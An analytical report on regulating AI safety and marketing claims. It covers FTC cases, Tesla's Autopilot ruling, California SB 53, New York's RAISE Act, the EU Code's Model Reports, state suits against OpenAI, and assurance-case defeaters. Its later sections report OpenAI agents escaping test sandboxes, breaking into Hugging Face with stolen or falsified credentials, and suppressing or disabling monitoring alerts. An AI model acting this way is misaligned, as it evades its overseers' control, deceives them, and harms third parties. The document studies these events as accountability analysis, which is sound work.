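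IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, claimed that its product had "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this. A claim of zero bias is unusually easy to refute, because one sound test that finds a difference between groups is enough. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology undermined the company's claims. IntelliVision had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people. The FTC made its order final in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies to Do What* (2025).

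IntelliVision's order took about a month to become final and Workado's about four. Most of the delay in these cases seems to come earlier, while a regulator learns about a claim and builds a case against it.

### Pieces and the meaning of an error rate

The Texas case against Pieces Technologies ended differently because the company did not have to withdraw its figures. Pieces makes software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions for their doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a model makes up. Both limits equal 1 per 100,000, so the second tells a customer nothing new unless they know how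 "severe" differs from "critical".

Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. If it means errors per summary, the company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough to draw that sample, but a doctor who spent two minutes on each of the 300,000 would need 10,000 hours. If the company used software instead, the result depends on how many errors the software misses.

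The Texas attorney general's office concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied this and said it had reported its rate accurately. It pointed out that the industry has no standard way to classify such errors by severity. Many AI safety measurements also lack a standard, which makes it easier for a company to defend a figure that nobody else can reproduce.

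Under the agreement, Pieces must explain what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it. It must also give customers documentation of its products' known limitations and risks. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that the agreement lasts five years and carries no financial penalty, and that, according to the company, Texas can rescind it after one year. Under the state law reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, a breach of the agreement is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove one unless Pieces rebuts it.

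Disclosure may be more useful than a ban for a claim like this one. A hospital that knows how Pieces defines a severe error can count such errors in its own records and decide whether to believe the claimed rate. But the agreement leaves that checking to the hospital and doesn't set a number of errors at which Pieces must withdraw the claim.

### Claims that were false from the start

Many AI washing cases concern products that barely existed or promised earnings that never came. In the "Active Listening" case, CMG Media and two smaller firms told small businesses that an AI tool would pick up relevant conversations through smart devices and use them to target advertisements, and that the people overheard had consented. The FTC alleged that the firms collected no voice data and were reselling email lists at a large markup, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement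 in business-to-business context* (2026). The public was safer than if the tool had worked as advertised.

Air AI sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. It also sold coaching and promised large earnings. CFO Dive reports that a settlement bans the company and its owners from marketing business opportunities. The court entered an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because they could not pay. The $50,000 they will pay is less than 0.3% of what customers lost.

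DoNotPay, one of the companies in the FTC's September 2024 sweep of AI cases, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the service did not live up to that description, and issued its order in January 2025.

The SEC's cases are about what companies told investors. It brought the first in 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over how they described their use of AI. In 2025 it brought a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, writes that the SEC's technology unit has since made AI misrepresentations a priority, and that shareholders have also filed several suits.

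A company knows from the first day whether it uses the AI it describes. A revocation condition would have added little in these cases, because the claims were already false when they were made. The firms selling "Active Listening", a tool that did not exist, would presumably have written a condition that never triggered or hired a fake monitor.

### Tesla's suspended penalty

California's case against Tesla comes closer to automatic revocation, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, announced a penalty in advance and made it depend on whether Tesla changed its marketing. From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and its website described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State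 Law* (2025), the cars could not drive themselves then and still could not in December 2025.

The DMV dates its formal accusations against Tesla to November 2023, although Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) puts them in 2022. Tesla then changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept "Autopilot". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, a judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars.

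On December 16 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days (90 according to Insurance Journal) to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began. Tesla could avoid the suspension by confirming either that it had stopped using the name or that its cars could operate without a person actively monitoring them.

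On February 17, 2026, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. After more than four and a half years of advertising, Tesla made the change about two months after it was given a deadline and faced losing a month of sales in its biggest US market.

The DMV had this power because Tesla needs a license to sell cars. Most AI developers need no license to sell access to a model, so a regulator has nothing equivalent to suspend. The condition also came only after the DMV had won its case. If Tesla had accepted the same terms in 2021, it and the DMV would have had much less to argue about.

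Tesla is still contesting the ruling. It pointed out that no customer had complained, and in February it asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, which it called "deeply flawed", according to Konnath (2026) in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. In *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, Electrek questioned why Tesla would fight a ruling it had already obeyed. One reason may be that a company can easily drop a word, while an official finding of false advertising could help people who sue it later. Tesla's customers have had less success than the DMV. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers bring class action claims over its self-driving statements, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

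### The order that the FTC took back

A regulator can also revoke its own order. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant whose uses included drafting customer reviews. In December 2024, the FTC banned the company from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The agency set the ban aside on December 22, 2025.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the original complaint did not describe a violation. The first charge was that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people. The commissioners said this theory applies when a supplier gives a seller deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use the product to deceive. They found none of these situations in the complaint, which did not allege that anyone had published a false review. Rytr's tool also had honest uses, such as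 writing a first draft for a customer to edit.

The second charge was unfairness, which requires actual or likely substantial injury that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers. The commissioners found no facts in the complaint to support this charge either. They concluded that the order protected nobody and burdened AI innovation, contrary to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, and another commissioner had dissented from the original order in 2024 on similar grounds.

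The FTC's 2024 majority had interpreted the same facts differently. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* recounts the majority's argument that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people write fake reviews, since it produced convincing detail from very little input. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, which is suspicious because hardly anyone has that many honest reviews to write. But this is evidence of what Rytr's users may have done, and the FTC could have strengthened its case by finding some of the reviews online.

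The Rytr case did not concern the company's own advertising, so the reversal does not weaken the rule that companies need evidence for their claims. The commissioners wrote that they would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited the DoNotPay order as an example. They had also approved the Workado order a month after the AI Action Plan came out.

A consent order may be less durable than it looks. The White House's AI plan directed the FTC to review all its final orders, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* describes the Rytr decision as the first result. Workado's order is supposed to last 20 years, but later commissioners could end it much sooner if they decided the public interest required it.

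### How few cases concern safety

DLA Piper counted thirteen AI washing cases brought by the FTC from 2024 to May 2026. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. In August 2026, Fleischaker put the number at more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so either the two used different definitions or one of them is wrong.

On either count, safety is a minor theme. Among the FTC's cases against Workado, Evolv, IntelliVision, DoNotPay, Air AI and the "Active Listening" firms, only Evolv's is plainly about physical safety. IntelliVision's is partly so, because the company also claimed that nobody could fool its software with a photo, which matters if the software controls a door. The Texas attorney general presented the Pieces case as one about safety, but Pieces objected that the word "safety" never appears in the agreement. None of these companies develops frontier models.

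The FTC could apply the same rules to a frontier developer, but the investigation would be harder. The FTC was able to show that Workado's claim was wrong with a test that the model's developers had already run. To challenge a claim about what a frontier model cannot do, it might need unreleased test results and people who could interpret them.

### What enforcement can and cannot do

Enforcement works best at changing what a company may say next. An order like Workado's turns a general duty to hold evidence into a specific one, with records to inspect and a penalty for each violation. If OpenAI had been under such an order when its agents broke into Hugging Face, it could not have repeated its claim about Sol's and Terra's limits in a new advertisement without evidence that took the break-in into account. But the order would not have alerted the public that the original claim was now in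 doubt, and OpenAI would have decided for itself whether its evidence was still good enough.

Enforcement is much worse at ending a claim soon after it fails. Evolv's customers waited two years after the first reports of bad tests. If the regulators are right, nearly all of these claims were false or unsupported when the companies first made them, and such cases are easier to bring. A developer whose claim was sound in February but failed in May would have a better defense, which a regulator would probably take longer to overcome.

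The FTC also has limited power to make a company pay for a false claim. DLA Piper notes that in a case like "Active Listening", where the FTC alleged only violations of the FTC Act, it would have had to win a final order in its own proceedings and then sue in federal court for money. The firms avoided that by settling. Even the right to cancel that Evolv offered its schools was controversial within the agency. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the case but not that part of the order. Ferguson supported both, but said the provision was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

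A consent order could avoid some of these problems by borrowing from the Tesla ruling. When it settled, the company would agree to a test, a threshold and a payment, and its next claim would lapse if the result crossed the threshold. Workado, for example, could have advertised a new accuracy figure as long as an outside tester's quarterly results supported it. The FTC would then have to prove only that the result was too low, not that the company had deceived anyone.

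## Laws that hold frontier developers to their safety statements

A consent order like Workado's restricts one company, and only after a regulator has built a case against it. Newer rules apply in advance to every large frontier developer. California requires these companies to publish safety rules and follow them, and New York will require the same from January 2027. In the European Union, developers that sign a voluntary code must tell a regulator what would undermine their argument that a model is safe enough to release. Ten US states have also sued OpenAI, mostly under older laws against deceiving consumers.

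None of these rules makes a company withdraw a public claim as soon as it stops being true. The European code comes closest, because a developer must list in advance the conditions that would undermine its argument and update a report to the regulator when one occurs. But the developer can leave its public claims as they are.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model (full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

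California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Compliance was voluntary before SB 53, but a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. The developer still chooses what the framework requires, so California can hold it only to the commitments it wrote.

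SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law probably covers a claim that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons, but not a claim that a chatbot is suitable for children.

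The ban exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly summary. The past tense suggests that a court should consider what the developer knew when it made the statement, much as the FTC does with substantiation. OpenAI could argue that it honestly based its July 9 claim about Sol and Terra on its tests. If a court agreed, the exception would protect the claim even if the Hugging Face break-in had proved it wrong.

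Like the FTC's policy statements, SB 53 doesn't settle whether a developer that leaves a statement online is still making it. If it is, OpenAI would have more trouble using the exception after it disclosed the break-in on July 21. Otherwise, the ban doesn't apply to a claim that was reasonable in early July and became misleading two weeks later.

The rules on documents leave a similar gap. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It does not have to publish another summary until it releases another new or substantially modified model, even if someone discovers, for example, a new way around the existing model's filter.

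SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which prevents it from quietly deleting a rule. However, the law does not require notice before the change takes effect, so a developer could presumably relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version and publish the explanation a few weeks later.

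### What California learns after a failure

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The July break-in may not qualify as an incident that the developer must report to the state. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the damage from copying private data from Hugging Face is presumably far below the $1 billion threshold. The best fit is a fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the behavior must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must not come from a test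 designed to provoke it. According to the Assembly's summary, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. As a result, a developer could have strong evidence against its claim that its tests run in isolation and still not owe the state an incident report.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers could not use it to check a particular company's claim.

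SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An engineer who knew that a published claim about monitoring was false could therefore report it before an accident happened. This may be the law's most useful way of detecting violations, though it depends on someone being willing to come forward.

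Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does. The section also gives the state no way to make a company withdraw a statement.

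### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to enforce a framework with an unclear condition. OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

For models with high cybersecurity risk, the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. If the group was right about what the framework required and what OpenAI did, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

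OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, disagreed that they were ambiguous.

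The two readings lead to opposite results. If a High rating is enough, the condition was met on the day OpenAI announced the rating, and anyone could see that. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, somebody has to measure autonomy, and OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to do so. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't settle whether the model qualifies, because there is no agreed threshold for "long-range".

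On OpenAI's reading, the company wrote the condition, interpreted it, chose the tests and decided that the model had not met it. It may have done all this honestly, but a company determined to release the model could have reached the same conclusion, so the framework would have placed almost no limit on such a company. In this respect a vague condition is worse than none, because the public may believe a rule is in force when the developer can decide case by case whether it applies.

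SB 53 does not resolve the ambiguity. Its good-faith exception covers misleading statements, but not the separate duty to comply with a framework. If California sued over the missing safeguards, a court would have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not automatically excuse it. The exception would be much more useful in defending a public statement, such as OpenAI's comment that it was "confident in our compliance".

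If the framework already required both high cyber risk and autonomy, the safety report merely explained the existing rule. If a High rating alone had been enough, OpenAI was changing the rule, and SB 53 would have required it to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

Better drafting could have prevented most of this. The framework could have required the safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating, whatever its autonomy, or it could have named an autonomy test, a passing score and the person who runs the test. A rule for ambiguous wording would also help, such as "if this wording allows two readings, the stricter one applies until we publish a change". The public would still need evidence, perhaps from an outside auditor, that the safeguards were in place, but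 the argument would be about the safeguards rather than the framework's wording.

California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

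### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to SB 53 and will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

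The final version will require large frontier developers to implement, publish and adhere to frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. As with California's rule, the strength is that developers must follow their frameworks, and the weakness is that they largely choose the contents. The amendments also replaced a definition based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

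Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones. The amendments lowered these limits from $10 million and $30 million.

New York's more important addition may be a regulator that can write rules. The act gives this power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. If its authority extends that far, the office might require clearer conditions in frameworks, or a notice when a published safety result no longer holds. Developers would probably challenge an ambitious rule. In California, by contrast, an ambiguity like the one in OpenAI's framework may remain until the company rewrites the text or a court interprets it.

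### The European rule closest to a bound claim

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health, safety and security. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Its safety and security chapter contains the existing rule that comes closest to binding a safety claim to conditions that automatically revoke it.

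Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold".

SB 53 contains nothing like this list. Under Measure 7.2, a developer that judges a model acceptable because its filter stops nearly all requests for help with weapons would have to consider what could make that reasoning fail, much as engineers look for defeaters in a safety argument. It might list a failed monthly test, as in the earlier filter example. But the measure does not require a number, an outside tester or even a condition that outsiders could observe. A signatory could write "a material decline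 in the effectiveness of our safeguards", which leaves as much room for argument as the framework wording did in the Codex dispute.

Measure 7.6 sets out what happens next. A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". One example in the Code is that a condition on the signatory's own list has occurred. Other examples are:

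- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, including through further training, new tools or more computing power
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- developments that show the earlier assessment to be materially inaccurate, such as much better testing methods

These examples partly make up for a weak list, because a break-in by a developer's agents could require an update even if the developer failed to foresee it. The July attack looks like sufficient grounds for an update in the case of GPT-5.6, since Sol took part. It might also give other developers reason to reconsider their own reports, because the Code counts incidents involving models with materially similar capabilities.

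For each update, the signatory must repeat the full risk assessment. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess. The new report must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

### Deadlines and readers

The Code sets firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a looser one for updating the argument that an incident may have undermined.

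| Event | What the signatory owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds to think the justification is materially undermined | An updated Model Report | A "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds |
| A deliberate change to a model that requires an update | A full risk assessment and an updated report | Before the changed model reaches the market |
| Six months pass for one of its most capable models | An updated report, with some exceptions | At least every six months |
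| The signatory approves an update | Access for the AI Office | Five business days |
| A model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure | An initial incident report | Two days after learning of the model's involvement |
| A model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | An initial incident report | Five days after learning of the model's involvement |
| A model is involved in a death | An initial incident report | Ten days after learning of the model's involvement |

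A company has five business days to share an updated report with the AI Office, counted from when it approves the update under its own procedures. A slow internal review therefore delays the AI Office's access, although at some point the delay would become unreasonable. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 business days to hand over the full report, but it must provide an interim version without delay that includes the justification and the conditions that would undermine it.

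The six-month rule also exempts a signatory from a routine update if the model's capabilities and behavior have not changed, or if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month. But an unchanged model can become more dangerous when attackers find a new method. The developer would then have to provide an update only if it recognized that the method had undermined its justification.

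The AI Office sees the whole report, except what national security law requires the company to remove. The public sees much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may also remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The Code does not specifically require it to include the conditions listed under Measure 7.2, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether one of them has been met.

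Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update a report, not to retract a public claim. If a developer's filter fails its monthly test and the developer sends the AI Office a revised report on time, the developer has complied, even if its website still advertises that at most 1 in 100 prohibited requests gets past the filter. EU consumer law separately bans misleading advertising, but someone would have to enforce it against the website's claim.

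The rule could be extended to public claims fairly easily, because signatories already have to write the conditions, watch for them and date their updates. The Code could also require a signatory to publish a notice whenever a listed condition occurred. The notice could be a single line stating that the signatory's earlier safety justification was under review, without details that might help an attacker.

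### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the measures on Model Reports. Meta refused to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can show this another way, so it doesn't have to produce the list that Measure 7.2 requires.

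On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

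These penalties are for breaking the act, not the Code as such. According to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. But if a signatory ignored a condition that it had listed as a reason for a new assessment, its own list would give the Commission useful evidence that the company had neglected its legal duty to assess and reduce risks.

### Florida and eight other states sue

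US states can also use laws that weren't written for frontier AI. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The ten counts include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida wants damages, a court order against the alleged practices, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, the penalties for 100 users could reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

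SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI and Altman of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings". If Florida proves this, the warnings would help show that OpenAI had reason to doubt its safety claims while it was making them.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as separate but coordinated, with the same lawyers and large identical passages. The states contend that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

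These suits cover claims that matter to parents, such as whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager. SB 53 mostly leaves these out because it focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills 50 people. A revoking condition is harder to write for "safe for teenagers" than for a filter's miss rate, because the company would first have to decide which harms count and how many would make the claim false. Without such a condition, each state has to prove what the company's assurances implied and why they were misleading.

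### California's case about monitoring and containment

California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns what OpenAI told people about how it tests its models, which is closer to the kind of claim a company could bind to revocation conditions. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments (sandboxes) strong enough to keep models from breaking out and causing real damage. OpenAI also allegedly assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

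The state contends that these assurances misled customers and the public. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing and, in the weeks before the July attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

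No court has tested these allegations. The complaint's introduction also paraphrases OpenAI's assurances instead of quoting them, and the exact words will matter. OpenAI did not run its programs for reading models' reasoning on the evaluations that led to the break-in. That is strong evidence against a claim like "we constantly monitor every test", but not against "we monitor our tests", which could be true if OpenAI monitored most of them. Similarly, a sandbox can be "secure" by industry standards and still have a flaw that a capable model finds.

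The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statutes. In a reader's breakdown of the complaint, Vinyas (2026, *Vinyas's Shortform*) distinguishes the alleged deception from the claim that it was unfair to develop such capable models without adequate safeguards. The state also treats the agents' use of stolen or falsified credentials to enter other companies' systems as deceptive. OpenAI could therefore defeat the claim about its public statements and still lose on its conduct.

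The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, even though that law bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. One possible reason is that under SB 53 the state would have to connect the statements to a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Another is that the only remedy under SB 53 is a penalty, whereas California wants a court to change what OpenAI does. The Unfair Competition Law also has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception, so a statement that is likely to deceive the public can violate that law even if the company believed the statement.

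California is asking for civil penalties, an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

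The first part of this reply is more relevant to OpenAI's safeguards than to its statements. If every leading developer struggles to contain its agents, a court might be slower to call OpenAI's precautions unreasonable, but that wouldn't make its assurances accurate. OpenAI's better argument on deception would be that its audience knew no test environment was perfect and did not take words like "secure" as a guarantee. That argument might work for a technical report but would be harder to make about a statement to the general public.

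The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI maintains it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Whichever account is right, the dispute shows how much a state must find out before it can challenge a claim about internal testing. Boone notes that California also cites OpenAI's more recent disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

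A bound claim would have needed much less investigation. Suppose OpenAI had published the statement "our cyber evaluations run without internet access" with the condition that it lapses if any agent reaches the internet against the rules. The claim would have lapsed in late May, when an internal team saw an agent do that, though the team would still have had to tell whoever maintained the claim. California filed its suit nearly six months later and still has to establish what OpenAI said, what it knew and how the public understood it.

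If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to stop repeating the assurances or to correct them, although SB 53's penalty section does not provide for such orders. The court could also attach a condition to future claims, as California's DMV did with Tesla's marketing. For example, it might let OpenAI describe its tests as isolated only while an independent check found no unauthorized internet connections.

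## Defeaters, or what would undo a safety argument

Measure 7.2 of the EU Code calls for developers to list the conditions that would undermine their safety justification, but it gives no method for finding them. Safety engineers set out the argument for a claim step by step, attach each doubt (which they call a defeater) to the step it threatens, and trace what happens to the claim if the doubt is right. They normally do this in private while they build a system, and it takes some work to turn their doubts into public revocation conditions.

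### How an assurance case fits together

An assurance case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and argument steps in between. In the filter example, the top claim is that at most 1 in 100 prohibited requests gets past the filter, and the evidence is the February test in which 31 of 5,000 did. To connect the evidence to the claim, the company must show that the 5,000 requests were a fair sample of what the filter will face, and that the public product uses the version it tested. Rushby writes in *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases* that ordinary software needs much the same support: test results, an account of how engineers chose the tests, and version records confirming that they tested the deployed software.

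Assurance 2.0 is a strict version of this method. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) extends Assurance 2.0 with rules for handling defeaters. Engineers must justify every step in writing, and the lower claims together must imply the claim above them, not just suggest it. A step can also have a side claim, for example that the lower claims cover everything that matters.

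Assurance 2.0 separates a measurement from its meaning. "31 of 5,000 got past" is a measurement, while "the filter misses at most 1 in 100 such requests" is an interpretation that needs its own justification. To decide whether the evidence supports the interpretation, engineers can compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

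Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. A large positive value supports the claim, a value near zero leaves it unsupported, and a large negative value counts against it. For the filter, 31 misses in 5,000 would be almost 4 trillion times more likely if the true miss rate were 1 in 100 than if it were 2 in 100. This calculation assumes that the company drew the requests at random from those the claim covers.

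### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers call reasoning defeasible when it gives good support for a conclusion that new information could still overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives Roderick Chisholm's example: if something looks red, you may presume it is red, unless you learn that all the light around you is red. John Pollock developed this into a theory with two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. Learning about the red light gives you an undercutting defeater, because the object may still be red.

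A rebutting defeater for the filter claim would be a May test in which 3 in 100 requests got past the filter. An undercutting defeater would be finding that the filter's training data included most of the February test requests. The February result would then be poor evidence about new requests, although the true miss rate might still be below 1 in 100.

A company can therefore lose its reasonable basis for repeating a claim without learning that the claim is false. A public notice that the claim is "no longer supported" could cover both situations.

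Scott Sturgeon argued that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a belief about what the original belief was based on. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, disputes this. Whoever is right, a customer who reads that the February test was flawed can't tell whether this matters without knowing whether the safety claim depended on that test. Companies should therefore publish a claim's evidence along with its revocation conditions.

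### How one doubt reaches the top

Assurance 2.0 marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. When someone raises a defeater against a claim, or against the evidence or argument step directly beneath it, the claim becomes unsupported and stays that way until someone shows that the defeater is false or changes the argument to deal with it. A defeater can begin as a doubt with no evidence behind it, such as "I think there is something wrong here".

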